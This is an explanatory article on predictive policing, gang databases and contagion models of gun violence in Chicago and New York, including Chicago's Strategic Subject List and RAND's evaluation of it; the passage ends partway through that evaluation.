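# Predictive policing and gang databases in Chicago and New York: how police data and contagion models shape who is targeted

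## What police records measure, and how the two cities have used them

Predictive policing is the use of statistical models of past records to decide where police go or whom they focus on. Police departments kept most of these types of records long before they were used in models: victims' reports, arrests, street stops, and notes on who belongs to which gang. In the 2010s, the Chicago Police Department used such records to score people by their predicted risk of involvement in a shooting. In the 2000s and early 2010s, the New York City Police Department (NYPD) relied on mass street stops. Both departments also compiled long lists of alleged gang members.

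In both cities, most of the people officers stopped and listed were Black or Latino, and much of the dispute over these practices is about why. Gun violence is concentrated in a few neighborhoods and among a small number of people, most of them young men, so a list based on violence will be lopsided. Police also watch some neighborhoods more closely than others, which skews the lists toward people there. Both factors can operate at once, and it is rarely possible to tell from the records alone how much each contributes.

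### What each kind of record captures

Police records cover only conduct, real or suspected, that comes to an officer's attention. The types of record differ mainly in how much they depend on the officer.

Police learn of most shootings in which someone is wounded, because the victim usually goes to a hospital and hospital staff must report gunshot wounds, whether or not officers were patrolling nearby. Burglary and robbery counts depend more on victims deciding to call the police, and people who distrust the police or have other reasons to avoid them may not call. These are all still reported crimes, meaning that the record begins with someone other than an officer.

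Drug possession, carrying an illegal gun and drinking in the street have no victim to call the police. Officers have to find these offenses themselves, so the number recorded depends on how many officers a department sends and what it tells them to look for. Kost and Feuerherd (2026), in *NYC councilmember wants to ban tickets for spitting after arrest video circulates*, reported that NYPD officers issued more than 200,000 civil and criminal summonses over the last fiscal year in a push against "quality of life" offenses such as public urination and open containers of alcohol. Officers wrote 549 tickets for spitting in the same period, but that count is not a reasonable estimate of how often New Yorkers spit.

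Arrest data mix crimes that people report with crimes that police discover. A robbery arrest generally starts with a victim's call and a drug arrest with an officer's decision to search, but each counts as one arrest in the data. An arrest also records only what an officer believed at the time; prosecutors later drop many cases, and courts acquit some defendants. Researchers have used arrest records to draw co-arrest networks, maps in which a line joins any two people whom police arrested together. A shooting may appear on such a map because a hospital reported it, but the lines all come from police records.

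Officers choose whether to make a street stop, so the number of stops is nearly worthless as a measure of crime. But stop records, unlike arrest counts, often include the result of a search. If an officer searched for a weapon, the form should show whether the officer found one. The share of stops or searches that find what they were meant to find is called the hit rate, and researchers use it to test whether officers applied the same threshold of suspicion to everyone. The hit rate depends on officers filling out the forms, because a stop without a form is missing from the data.

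Gang labels are the police records least tied to a specific event. A gang database is a police list of people alleged to belong to gangs, and being listed usually requires no conviction. Each entry records someone's judgment that a person belongs to a gang, and it can remain after any grounds for that judgment are gone. ProPublica found that Chicago police data identified nearly 129,000 people as gang members and listed 13 people as 118 years old. Two people were listed as members of the Black Panthers, the Black political organization founded in the 1960s. One of them was 64 and had been arrested in 1987.

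### Equal offending, unequal arrests

Suppose a city has two areas, East and West, and residents of each commit 1,000 drug-possession offenses a year. The police department posts 10 officers in East and 30 in West, and each officer detects 1 percent of the offenses there. The officers make 100 arrests in East and 300 in West. An analyst with only the arrest file will conclude that West has three times as much drug crime as East.

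The same arrest counts could also come from a city where patrol is equal and offending is unequal. If 20 officers patrol each area, and residents of East commit 500 offenses while residents of West commit 1,500, the totals are again 100 and 300 arrests. The arrest counts alone can't distinguish this case from the one with unequal patrol and equal offending, but patrol numbers can. With unequal patrol and equal offending, every officer makes 10 arrests a year, whereas here an officer makes 5 in East and 15 in West. A survey of drug use might also help, as might data on crimes that victims report.

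Suppose the department in the first city acts on its file and moves five officers from East to West because West looks worse. Residents offend as before, but officers now make 50 arrests in East and 350 in West, so the gap widens from three to one to seven to one. In this feedback loop, predictions direct enforcement, enforcement produces records, and the records shape the next predictions.

The example shows only that a loop can arise, because it assumes the conditions that produce one. A real department also hears about crimes from victims, and it may have sent more officers to West because of shootings there.

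### Places, people and handmade lists

Place-based prediction forecasts where crime will occur. Typically, software divides the city into small cells, weighs the recent crimes in each and marks a few cells for extra patrol. Person-based prediction forecasts which individuals will become shooters, gunshot victims or arrestees. The best-known American example is Chicago's Strategic Subject List, which scored people by their predicted risk of involvement in a shooting. A mistaken score affects one person, who may never learn of it, while a mistaken place-based forecast sends a patrol car to a quiet corner and affects everyone there.

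Like Chicago's scored list, a gang database is a file of names for police to consult, but officers add the names by hand, whereas a formula produced the Chicago scores. Under the NYPD's *Criminal Group Database* (2026) policy, nobody can be added automatically to the database of that name. An officer from one of a few specialist units writes a recommendation, which a supervisor and then a team of analysts review. The department had also planned to state in the policy that the database uses no artificial intelligence or machine learning. It kept the rule about manual entry but cut that statement after public comments pointed out that those terms have no industry-standard definitions.

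Police can use gang database entries to forecast violence even when officers make the entries by hand. Courthouse News' *Civil rights groups blast NYPD gang database as racist, arbitrary* (2025) reported the department's defense of the database, which was that one gang shooting leads to a retaliatory shooting, which leads to another. The department argued that if police can see a victim's gang, its rivals and where those rivals are based, they can send officers there before anyone retaliates. Officers draw this inference without a model, but researchers in Chicago tried to put the same premise, that one shooting raises the risk of another among connected people, into equations.

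A manually compiled list can also be subject to feedback. The NYPD reviews each adult in its database every three years and each minor every two, and one of the grounds for keeping a person in is an arrest for a violent crime, for possessing a weapon or for a crime that furthers the group's activities. If being in the database draws police attention, and that attention leads to such an arrest, the entry helps cause its own renewal. Under the department's policy, being in the database is not by itself grounds for a stop or an arrest, but people suing the city allege that police stop people for it anyway. The stops they describe are mostly for things like jaywalking, and a jaywalking arrest would not ordinarily meet the renewal rule, so this feedback may be weak even if their account is accurate.

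### What justifies a stop, and what justifies a label

The legal standard for a street stop comes from *Terry v. Ohio*, a 1968 US Supreme Court decision. A Cleveland detective had watched two men take turns walking past a shop window and peering in, about a dozen times between them. He suspected that they were planning a robbery, patted them down and found pistols. The Court upheld the search. Under the standard that grew out of the case, an officer may briefly stop a person on reasonable suspicion of a crime, which must rest on specific facts the officer can put into words, not on a hunch. To pat the person down, the officer must also reasonably suspect that he or she is armed and dangerous. Reasonable suspicion is a lower standard than the probable cause required for an arrest, and it is the legal basis for what New Yorkers call stop-and-frisk.

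A gang label requires less than a stop, although the standards can be worded similarly. One route into New York's database requires a "reasonable belief" that the person is a gang member, supported by two independent sources. On paper, that might be as much evidence as many stops have. But the belief is about membership in a group, which is not in itself a crime, so police need not suspect the person of any particular offense. The other route is the person's own acknowledgment of membership, which can be a social media post. According to the complaint, as summarized by federal judge Brian Cogan in *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2025), a post reading "Happy birthday gang" was enough under the rules the NYPD published in 2021.

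The NYPD's gang database is also subject to fewer outside checks than police stops are. People know when police stop them, and if a stop leads to a prosecution, a judge can examine the officer's grounds and throw out the evidence. The NYPD needs no court authorization to use the database, and its policy provides for notice to the parents of minors but not to adults who are listed. The gang label also lasts longer than a stop, which usually ends within minutes. When an officer looks up a listed person in the Domain Awareness System, the NYPD's general search tool, the name of the alleged gang appears with the result.

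### The two cities since the 2000s

Chicago police began piloting the Strategic Subject List around 2013, around the time sociologists were using the department's arrest records to trace how shootings clustered in social networks. Street stops came under scrutiny in 2015, and since 2016 officers have had to file a detailed report on each one. In 2019 the department retired the list, and the city's inspector general published a critical review of the department's gang records. In 2023 a new civilian oversight commission voted to end the gang database.

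In New York, officers recorded hundreds of thousands of stops a year around 2011, when the practice peaked. In 2013 a federal court held in *Floyd v. City of New York* that the NYPD's use of stop-and-frisk violated the constitutional rights of Black and Hispanic residents. The department has run its gang database since at least 2013. In June 2018 its chief of detectives told the City Council that it was tracking 17,500 "active" members of criminal groups. A 2020 law required the department to publish its rules, and in 2023 it narrowed them after criticism from the inspector general who oversees it. The number of people in the database fell from 16,141 in December 2022 to 8,563 in October 2025, according to the New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD Reviews NYPD's Response* (2025). On April 30, 2025, four legal organizations and a law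 firm filed the lawsuit mentioned earlier, according to the Legal Aid Society's *Civil Rights and Legal Organizations File Lawsuit* (2025). In December 2025 Cogan let the claims against the city proceed but declined to certify a class action at that stage. Amsterdam News' *Calls grow for Mamdani to abolish the NYPD gang database* (2026) reported that the database was still in use in April 2026 and that a council bill to abolish it was pending. Mayor Zohran Mamdani had backed the bill in September 2025, but by April he was speaking of reforms under discussion.

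The plaintiffs regard the gang database as stop-and-frisk in a new form. By their account, as Cogan sets it out, recorded stops fell by 74.6 percent in the years after *Floyd*, while the number of people the NYPD entered as active gang members rose by a similar margin, 99 percent of them Black or Latino. The timing fits their claim but is weak evidence by itself, because one practice can decline while another grows without the second replacing the first. The figure for stops also covers only those that officers recorded.

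Research on the two cities is uneven, in large part because of what each department recorded and released. Researchers in Chicago had arrest and shooting records detailed enough to build networks from, and the department then began using a person-based score, so most of what is known about network prediction of gun violence comes from there. Chicago police also stopped large numbers of pedestrians, but New York has data on recorded stops since 2003, including the person's race, the officer's stated reason and the result of any search, and years of litigation gave experts reason to analyze them. Most tests for bias in stops therefore use New York data, and it is uncertain how well their results, or Chicago's network findings, would apply to the other city.

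Both cities kept gang databases, and most of the evidence about them comes from audits, court papers, and files that journalists and advocates obtained. These sources can show who is on a list and how carefully officers added them, but they provide little evidence about whether the list prevents violence. At a 2024 City Council hearing, police officials called New York's database key to preventing gun violence but could not say exactly how many shootings it had prevented, according to Amsterdam News.

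## Models of gun violence spreading through arrest networks

Researchers have combined Chicago's arrest and shooting records to ask whether one person's gunshot injury raises the risk to people around them. They first measured how unevenly gunshot injuries are distributed across the city's population, then built a model of how one injury might lead to another. All of this work estimates who will get shot, and the data do not include who fired.

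### How concentrated gunshot injuries are

Gunshot injuries are rare in Chicago as a whole. For 2006 to 2012, the rate of nonfatal gunshot injuries was 46.5 per 100,000 residents, according to a Chicago magazine article on the sociologist Andrew Papachristos. The rate was 1.62 for white residents, 28.72 for Hispanic residents and 112.83 for Black residents. For Black men aged 18 to 34, it was about 600, or roughly 1 in 170.

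Even in that last group, the great majority are never injured, so age, sex and race are poor predictors of who will become a victim. Papachristos looked instead at co-arrest networks, which criminologists usually call co-offending networks. In 2013 he found that a small part of one neighborhood's network contained 41 percent of its homicide victims, according to Chicago magazine's *How Violence Cascades Through Chicago*. The closer people's ties to earlier victims, the higher their risk of being killed.

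In a later citywide study, *Tragic, but not random*, Papachristos, Wildeman and Roberto (2015) found that 70 percent of Chicago's nonfatal gunshot victims over six years were in co-arrest networks containing less than 6 percent of the population. By those figures, people in the networks were on average at least 36 times as likely to be victims as people outside them. Within the networks, a person's odds of injury rose with exposure to other victims, and even a little exposure was associated with much higher odds.

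That is strong evidence of concentration, but several explanations fit it. Police had arrested everyone in these networks, and activities that get people arrested together, such as selling drugs on a corner, are dangerous whether or not a friend has been shot. If injuries spread, the earlier victim's shooting should change the later victim's risk, but a map of who knows whom can't show that without dates.

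### The self-exciting model

In 2017, Green, Horel and Papachristos added the dates in *Modeling Contagion Through Social Networks to Explain and Predict Gunshot Violence*, published in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They started with records of 1,189,225 arrests in Chicago from 2006 to 2014, involving 462,516 people, and 16,399 shootings with 14,695 victims. They left out suicides, accidents and shootings by police, according to *Communications of the ACM*.

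The researchers used these records to build a co-arrest network and kept only its largest connected component, the largest group in which a chain of co-arrests links every person to every other. This component contained 138,163 people, about 30 percent of everyone arrested. Within it, 9,773 people (7 percent) were shot, some more than once, for a total of 11,123 shootings.

Earlier researchers had mostly modeled gun violence as an airborne disease, with risk spreading to whoever is nearby. Green and colleagues compared it to a bloodborne disease, which passes only between people who have a particular kind of contact. If so, a person living on a violent block could be at little risk, while friendships could put someone at high risk even if he lived elsewhere.

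To test the idea they used a self-exciting process, a statistical model in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. Statisticians also call it a Hawkes process, and seismologists use it for aftershocks. In general form, the rate at which person *i* becomes a gunshot victim at time *t* is:

λᵢ(t) = μ(t) + Σⱼ α · g(dᵢⱼ) · f(t − tⱼ)

The first term, μ(t), is the background rate, the risk a person would face if nobody in the network had been shot. It rises and falls with the seasons. The second term adds up the risk contributed by each earlier shooting *j*. The constant α sets how strong this effect is. The function g shrinks as dᵢⱼ, the number of co-arrest links separating the earlier victim from person *i*, gets larger, and f shrinks as time passes since tⱼ, the date of the shooting. So a shooting last week of someone arrested with you adds a lot to your rate, and a shooting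 three years ago of a distant contact adds almost nothing.

Fitting the model means finding the background rate, the strength of the effect and the decay rates that best account for the recorded sequence of victims and dates.

### An example with three people

In a simplified example, police have arrested Adam with Brian and Brian with Carl, but never Adam with Carl, so Adam and Carl are two links apart. Each man's background rate of being shot is 1 in 100,000 per day, which is close to what the Chicago study's totals imply. The other numbers are invented. A shooting adds 8 in 100,000 to the daily rate of anyone one link from the victim and 2 in 100,000 to that of anyone two links away, and the added risk halves every 50 days.

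Adam is shot on day 0, Brian on day 50 and Carl on day 100. The table gives each man's rate on the day he is shot, in units of 1 in 100,000 per day.

| Victim | Background | Added by Adam's shooting | Added by Brian's shooting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam (day 0) | 1 | – | – | 1 |
| Brian (day 50) | 1 | 4 | – | 5 |
| Carl (day 100) | 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 5.5 |

The chance that a shooting came from a given source is that source's contribution divided by the total. Ko, Zhang and Holbrook (2026) give this as the general formula for such models in *Scaling Hawkes Processes*. There is an 80 percent chance that Brian's shooting came from Adam's. For Carl's shooting, the chances are 73 percent that it came from Brian's, 9 percent that it came from Adam's and 18 percent that it was background.

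If an analyst assigns each shooting to its most likely source, the shootings form a chain from Adam to Brian to Carl. Two of the three shootings count as contagion, and the average gap between linked shootings is 50 days.

### Where the 63 percent and the 125 days come from

Green and colleagues attributed 7,016 of the 11,123 shootings, or 63 percent, to contagion. They classified the other 4,107 as background shootings, each of which started a cascade, meaning that shooting and all the later ones traced back to it. The cascades averaged 2.7 shootings each (11,123 divided by 4,107).

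That average is a little misleading because most cascades, more than 3,400, consisted of a single victim. The 680 that involved more than one person averaged about 11 shootings each, and the largest included 469 people.

The 63 percent is an estimate of the share of shootings in the network's largest component that would not have happened when they did without an earlier shooting, and it holds only if the model is right. Chicago Policy Review's *Using Social Networks to Predict Gun Violence in Chicago* (2017) misdescribed it as the share of victims who were connected to another victim, which can be counted without a model. The shootings attributed to contagion were 43 percent of all 16,399 in the original data, and the model does not apply to the third of shootings that fell outside the network.

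The 125-day figure is the average gap between a victim's shooting and that of his "infector", the earlier victim whose shooting contributed most to his risk. The median gap was 83 days; a minority of long gaps pulls up the average. Papachristos told Chicago magazine that the people around a victim are at severe risk for three to four months. The researchers inferred who infected whom rather than observing it. They used a formula that gives more weight to recent shootings of close contacts, then measured the gaps between the inferred pairs.

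Both numbers depend heavily on the background term. Suppose Adam, Brian and Carl all sell drugs on the same corner, which alone gives each of them a daily risk of 6 in 100,000. Brian's total rate on day 50 is then 10 and Carl's on day 100 is 10.5, so background is the most likely source of all three shootings. The share attributed to contagion drops from two in three to zero, although the victims, dates and ties are the same. Refitting the model would probably also shrink the estimated effect of each shooting, since there would be less clustering left to explain.

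Green and colleagues describe a contagion model in which exposure to gun violence came from two sources, social contagion and seasonal variation. The seasonal background rate changes over the year but is the same for a 19-year-old on a contested corner and a 50-year-old whom police arrested once. If risk varies between people, and co-arrests tend to link people at similar risk, the background rate will be too low for the most dangerous parts of the network, and the model will count some of the excess violence there as contagion.

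### How well the model predicted victims

Green and colleagues compared three ways of ranking people by their risk of being shot on each day. One used only contagion, one used demographics (age, sex and where a person lived) and one combined the two. They counted how many victims were in the top 1 percent of each ranking, or about 1,380 people, on the day they were shot.

| Model | Victims in the top 1 percent | Share of victims | Improvement over demographics |
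|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 475 | 4.3% | – |
| Contagion | 589 | 5.3% | 24.0% |
| Combined | 728 | 6.5% | 53.3% |

A random list would have included about 1 percent of victims, so all three did much better than chance. The combined model did better than demographics alone, which suggests that recent shootings nearby in the network carry information about risk that age, sex and address do not. But demographics alone did more than four times as well as chance, which is hard to reconcile with a background rate that is the same for everyone.

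The best model missed more than 93 percent of victims, and nearly everyone it ranked highly on a given day was not shot that day. Over roughly eight years, a daily list of 1,380 names comes to about 4 million entries, or more than 5,000 for every victim identified. This is partly because the model had to predict the exact day of a shooting, so someone on the list who was shot the following week would not necessarily count as a success. Chicago Policy Review wrote that the combined model had identified over half of the victims, apparently mistaking the 53.3 percent improvement for the share identified.

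The percentages in the table also match shares of all 11,123 shootings. This suggests that the researchers tested the model on the same shootings they had fitted it to, so it would probably do somewhat worse on shootings in later years.

Green told Communications of the ACM that the study was about who was getting shot, which made it a matter for public health. Green, Horel and Papachristos recommended social services for likely victims and opposed extra police surveillance of them, at a time when Chicago police were already using the Strategic Subject List. A high score in their model is not evidence that a person will shoot someone. The term "infector" refers to an earlier victim, who may have had no part in any violence beyond being shot.

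For the same reason, the cascades do not directly support the NYPD's argument for its gang database, which assumes that one gang shooting leads to a retaliatory one. Retaliation should mostly hit the other side, while people whom police arrest together are usually on the same side. A feud could still produce a cascade in two steps, if Adam's friends shoot a rival and the rival's friends then shoot Brian. But Adam and Brian might also just be doing the same dangerous things. Chicago magazine described the cascades as reflecting a general increase in risk, not necessarily chains of revenge.

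### Similar people and shared surroundings

Papachristos described the finding in causal terms in Yale Alumni Magazine's *Is gun violence catching?*, saying that when someone in your network becomes a victim, your own risk goes up. The epidemiologist Charles Branas, who wrote a commentary to accompany the study, went further, telling PBS that the paper was "one of the first to prove gun violence functions like a disease".

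If Adam's shooting helps cause Brian's, preventing the first will sometimes prevent the second, but if the two men merely have similar risks of being shot, protecting Adam does nothing for Brian. Either way, the prediction can be equally accurate, and an outreach worker who visits Brian because of Adam's shooting may be visiting the right person.

The standard objection comes from *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas 2010; journal version 2011), which argues that observational data generally can't separate contagion from homophily, the tendency of similar people to form ties. Shalizi and Thomas give the example of a parent asking a boy named Ian whether he would jump off a bridge if his friend Joey did. Ian might say yes because Joey inspired him, which would be contagion. Or the two might have become friends through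 a love of roller coasters, which came from a taste for thrills that also makes people jump off bridges, which would be homophily. They might also have a shared external reason to jump, such as being on a bridge that is falling down.

Their formal argument carries over easily to shootings. If Adam is shot, that is evidence about his hidden traits, such as how deeply he is involved in a dispute. People with similar traits tend to be tied together, so if Adam is tied to Brian, Adam's traits are evidence about Brian's. Brian's traits also affect his chance of being shot. Adam's shooting will therefore predict Brian's even if it has no effect on Brian. More data of the same kind does not solve this problem, because the traits remain hidden.

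Shalizi and Thomas also simulated the problem. They gave 400 imaginary people a hidden trait, made similar people more likely to become friends and had everyone name one friend. Each person's outcome then followed a trend set by their own trait, with no influence from anyone else. In about 77 percent of 5,000 runs, the usual regression showed a larger apparent effect of the named friend on the namer than of the namer on the friend. Other researchers had treated that asymmetry as a sign of real influence. Co-arrest ties have no direction, so researchers studying them can't look for that asymmetry.

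Unlike this simulation, the Chicago model has the exact timing of each event over many years. If Brian's risk is high but constant, his shooting should be no more likely just after Adam's than two years later. A cluster in time therefore counts against the simplest version of homophily, but not against causes that come and go. A dispute between two groups might put Adam and Brian in danger for the same four months and then end, and their shootings would fall close together without either causing the other. Shalizi and Thomas note that their result still holds when hidden traits change over time.

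*Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) distinguishes this second problem as environmental confounding, in which people with ties to each other share exposures that affect them both. It calls both kinds of confounding nearly ubiquitous in studies of contagion in social networks. Researchers could in principle control for homophily by measuring every trait that affects both ties and outcomes, but they usually lack such detailed data. Police files record age, sex and address, but are much less likely to show who owes money to whom or who has started carrying a gun.

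Identifying ties through arrests also misses many friends and relatives who have never been arrested together, so the network omits some routes along which violence might spread. Chicago Policy Review concluded that the study may therefore underestimate contagion. But arrest data could also make the study overestimate it. If officers respond to Adam's shooting by stopping his friends, they may arrest Brian and Carl together. That adds a tie between two men who were already in danger, in the place and month where the danger was greatest. A raid that ends in ten arrests for the same crime adds 45 ties, some perhaps between people who barely know each other.

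### Shuffling the dates

*The Contagiousness of Police Violence*, a later working draft by Horel, Campbell, Papachristos and colleagues, applied a similar model to shootings of civilians by Chicago police officers. Here the people in the network are the shooters. The researchers linked officers named on the same civilian complaint and studied 488 shootings by 418 officers between 2008 and 2015. They concluded that contagion had contributed to 141 of the shootings, or 29 percent.

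To separate contagion from homophily, the tendency of similar people to form ties, the researchers randomly reassigned the shooting dates among the officers 10,000 times. They left the officers and their ties unchanged. If officers who shoot are merely connected to others of the same type, this should not change the average time between connected officers' shootings. But the average rose from 739 days to 993, so connected officers' shootings were closer together in time than chance would produce.

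They repeated the test while shuffling dates only within groups of similar officers. The average gap was 994 days when they shuffled within racial groups, 991 within genders, 981 among officers with similar numbers of shootings, and 957 within police districts. Differences between districts therefore explain a little of the clustering, and the other traits explain almost none.

The date-shuffling test is good evidence against the claim that fixed differences between people explain everything. It is weaker evidence against shared causes that change over time, and the draft goes too far in concluding that no omitted variable is likely to account for the result. For example, two officers might join the same tactical team in 2010 and leave in 2012. They would be most likely to be named on the same complaint, and to shoot someone, during those years. Shuffling the dates would break up that pattern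 just as it would break up contagion. Shuffling within districts helps only if whole districts share the cause, and a team or a supervisor affects a much smaller group of officers.

The same problem arises with gunshot victims. Two men arrested together at 19 will tend to go through their most dangerous years at the same time, so their shootings would look like contagion in a test that compares the actual dates with dates shuffled across the network.

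### Gunshots in Washington

Charles Loeffler and Seth Flaxman's *Is Gun Violence Contagious?* (2016) used a model of the same family and reached a very different answer. It studied gunfire in Washington, DC, from 2010 to 2012, using a network of microphones that detects shots and locates them. Unlike arrest records, this data does not depend on an officer being present or a witness calling. The microphones picked up 6,668 incidents of gunfire in 2011, when police recorded 577 firearm assaults.

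They asked whether gunfire spreads or merely clusters. Shots are more common in some neighborhoods and on weekend nights, so many will occur close together even if none leads to another. Older tests can't distinguish spread from clustering. The Knox test, for example, counts pairs of events that are close in both space and time. In Washington, it found significant clustering within 134 meters and 11 minutes, and again within 2 kilometers and 14 days.

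In Loeffler and Flaxman's model, the effect of a shot fades with physical distance instead of network distance. The background rate follows a smoothed map of where gunfire usually happens and a smoothed record of how much gunfire there was citywide at the time. With that background, each incident triggered an average of only 0.13 more, typically within about 126 meters and 10 minutes. A hundred incidents would lead to about 15 more, counting those triggered in turn. Loeffler and Flaxman thought this pattern looked like single gunfights lasting a few minutes, and concluded that disease is a poor model for most gun violence.

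Loeffler and Flaxman's treatment of holidays shows how a shared cause can look like contagion. Their main analysis left out the days around New Year and the Fourth of July, when many people fire guns in celebration. Including those days raised their estimate of contagion from 0.13 to 0.43. Most people who fire into the air at midnight on New Year's Eve are presumably responding to the date. But the model smoothed the background rate over two weeks, so it couldn't capture a spike lasting one night and treated much of the celebratory gunfire as shots setting off other shots.

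Slides from 2022 on the website of the US National Academies list Chicago's 0.63 beside Washington's 0.13. The figures are comparable because every triggered event has one parent event, so the share of events that are triggered equals the average number each event triggers. The studies hardly contradict each other. Most of the gunfire in Washington hit nobody, and thousands of shots fired minutes apart would tend to determine the model's single rate of decay. If a shooting there led to another three months later and across town, the model would most likely have counted the second as background. Loeffler and Flaxman allowed that retaliation might spread through social networks in cities with larger and more established gangs, and said that researchers would have to separate such spread from ordinary clustering in the network.

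The newest estimate is higher than either. Ko and colleagues fitted a spatial model to 412,376 acts of gun violence across the United States from 2014 to 2024 and estimated that each led to 1.15 more. Any figure above 1 implies growth without limit, which cannot be true of gun violence for long. Their background rate changes over time but is the same everywhere in the country, so the model can only account for shootings being more common in Chicago than in open farmland by attributing them to earlier shootings nearby.

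| Study | Events | Background varies by | Further events per event | Time scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loeffler and Flaxman | Gunfire, Washington, DC, 2010–2012 | Place and date | 0.13 | 10 minutes |
| Green and colleagues | Gunshot victims in Chicago's co-arrest network, 2006–2014 | Season | 0.63 | 125 days |
| Ko and colleagues | Acts of gun violence, United States, 2014–2024 | Date | 1.15 | 76 weeks |

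Estimates of contagion are larger in the studies with a less detailed background. The studies differ in too many other ways to prove that the background is responsible, but a contagion term that captured whatever the background leaves out would produce this pattern.

Ko and colleagues write that they "cannot fully trust" their result because they did not compare the model with any competitor. They argue that researchers should choose between such models by how well each forecasts events it was not fitted to. For Chicago, researchers would give each person in the network his own background rate and test whether recent shootings among his contacts still improved the forecast. The network study's data end in 2014, so the test could use many later years of shootings. Even if the forecast clearly improved, a contact's shooting might be a sign of a dangerous few months rather than a cause of them.

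## Chicago's Strategic Subject List: how it worked and what evaluations found

Chicago police were ranking people by their ties to murder victims years before Green and colleagues published their contagion model in 2017. A police commander quoted by Black America Web (2012) said an early version covered people whom police had stopped or arrested with a murder victim in the past two years, and people two degrees removed from a victim. In 2013 this idea became the Strategic Subject List, which many officers and reporters called the "heat list". The department received $3.8 million in federal grants to develop the list and its successor, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020).

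### From co-arrest ties to a score for everyone arrested

Miles Wernick, an engineering professor at the Illinois Institute of Technology, led the team that built the model. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) describes the pilot version, which was meant to predict who would be murdered and had only two inputs. The first was the number of people arrested with the subject who had later become homicide victims. The second was the number of victims one step further away, who had been arrested with one of the subject's co-arrestees. The model counted these links over five years and gave recent ones more weight. It then fitted a quadratic curve, so each extra link raised the predicted risk by more than the last.

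The curve put the risk for people with many links at thousands of times that of the general public. Saunders and colleagues suspected that these figures reflected the shape of the curve more than real danger. The designers capped the score at "500+", meaning at least 500 times the normal risk.

Each of the city's 22 police districts was supposed to receive the names of its 20 highest scorers, plus everyone who scored 500 or higher. But staff at a police operations center first reviewed the names using department intelligence as well as the scores, so the 426 people put on the list on March 26, 2013 were not simply the highest scorers.

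Later versions scored everyone whom Chicago police had arrested in the previous four years, even those arrested only once for a nonviolent misdemeanor. These versions predicted whether a person would become a "party to violence", meaning the victim or the offender in a shooting, within 18 months. Gunshot victims with no arrest record got no score, because the department had no identifying number for them.

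| | Pilot (2013) | Version 5 (2016) | Crime and Victimization Risk Model (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 426 listed | 398,684 scored | 313,513 placed in tiers |
| Result | Multiple of normal risk, up to 500+ | Score from 0 to 500 | Risk tier |
| Inputs | Co-arrest links to homicide victims, at one and two steps | Times shot; times a victim of aggravated battery or assault; arrests for violence, weapons and narcotics; age at latest arrest; trend in criminal activity; gang affiliation | As in Version 5, without narcotics arrests and gang affiliation |

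None of these versions used race or sex as an input. The City of Chicago's *Strategic Subject List* page says this about Version 5, although the public data file it accompanies includes both.

It is less clear whether the later versions still used co-arrests. Police said they had moved away from social networks, and the Chicago Office of Inspector General wrote that co-arrests were no longer a variable by Version 5. But Wernick told South Side Weekly in 2017 that the model first scored each person's own record, then adjusted the result if people arrested with him had high scores. Both accounts could be accurate if the department did not count this adjustment as a variable. In that case, a person's score could still depend on the scores of people arrested with him, and nobody could tell from the published inputs.

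### Visits, warnings and a number on the dashboard

Police talked most about using the list for home visits, under a program called Custom Notifications. Officers arrived with a social worker or community member, told the person he was at risk and offered help such as job training or addiction treatment. They also warned him about prosecution. Under the department's written policy, if a person in the program was later arrested, "the highest possible charges will be pursued".

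Jonathan Lewin, the police official in charge of the list, told South Side Weekly that the score was one of several factors in choosing about 440 people for these visits. He also said the visits were the list's only operational use, but the department's orders included others. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General, district commanders could use a score as one of ten criteria for a program of enhanced prosecution of repeat offenders, and the list was also part of the department's gang strategy. Any officer could look up scores on an internal dashboard. From March 2015, officers also mentioned scores in the narrative sections of arrest reports, which prosecutors and other agencies could read.

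In 2016 the program's staff and police attempted 1,024 visits and completed 558, and 26 people attended a meeting where officers and social workers offered support, according to records that Chicago magazine reported. The magazine compared these figures with four gang raids over six months of that year, in which police arrested 280 people with scores. There were about twice as many completed visits as arrests of people with scores in the raids, so the figures don't support the magazine's suggestion that more people on the list were being arrested than approached for social services. They also don't show that scores led to the arrests, because by then almost anyone with a recent arrest had a score, and a gang raid anywhere in the city would have caught people on the list.

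The low attendance is more informative, although some people may have accepted help at home without going to a meeting. Karen Sheley of the American Civil Liberties Union of Illinois said her organization had requested, without success, records of who was offered services and who accepted them.

### Potential victims or suspects

According to Upturn, a nonprofit that studies technology and civil rights, Andrew Papachristos's research inspired the list, but he did not help create it or take part in visits to people on it. In 2013 he told the Chicago Tribune that spending time with people who are getting shot was like sharing needles.

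He was less sure what police should do about that danger. When researchers identify a group of people in a high-risk network, he said in remarks quoted by Upturn, "it's not clear exactly how to interpret that for policing". He also pointed out that putting someone on a list is much easier than taking them off. After the RAND Corporation, a research institute, published its evaluation of the pilot, he called on the department to disclose how people got onto the list and what it did with their names (Bryan, *CPD's 'Heat List' Should Be More Transparent, Police Researcher Says*). By 2017 he was distancing himself from the project. In an interview excerpted by the Cato Institute, he told the Chicago Sun-Times that his work identified potential victims and did not predict who would shoot someone.

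The pilot model also predicted only victimization, so the list at first departed from the research in how police interpreted the results. In 2014 a police commander told a reporter for The Verge, "If you end up on that list, there's a reason you're there." Later versions made the score itself ambiguous by combining victims and offenders. A score of 450 could belong to someone who had been shot twice or to someone with several arrests for violence, and officers who saw only the number could not tell which. They could open another tab on the dashboard to see graphs explaining the score, but the graphs did not give separate odds of shooting and being shot.

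### How RAND evaluated the pilot

RAND researchers Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood studied whether the list had reduced gun violence in the year after March 2013. They first had to find out what officers were doing with it.

Researchers interviewed commanders or their deputies in all 22 districts. In seven districts, officers were assigned to contact people on the list, usually at home. In ten, commanders told officers to make contact if they noticed someone on the list, especially if he was acting suspiciously. The other five did some of both. Headquarters had not told commanders what officers should say or do once they made contact.

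The researchers also watched 48 presentations at the department's crime-strategy meetings, where senior officers were meant to hold commanders accountable for using the list. More than two-thirds of the presentations did not mention it. Senior officers gave advice on it in fewer than one in five. Some of that advice was to stop arresting people on the list for minor offenses, because they would be released at once, and to find ways to detain them for longer. Saunders and colleagues questioned whether the pilot counted as a prevention strategy.

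#### Homicides across the city

The evaluation looked for a citywide effect using a time-series model of monthly homicides from 2004 to 2014. After accounting for the summer peak, the model estimated 3.9 fewer homicides a month once the list began, in a city that averaged 38.

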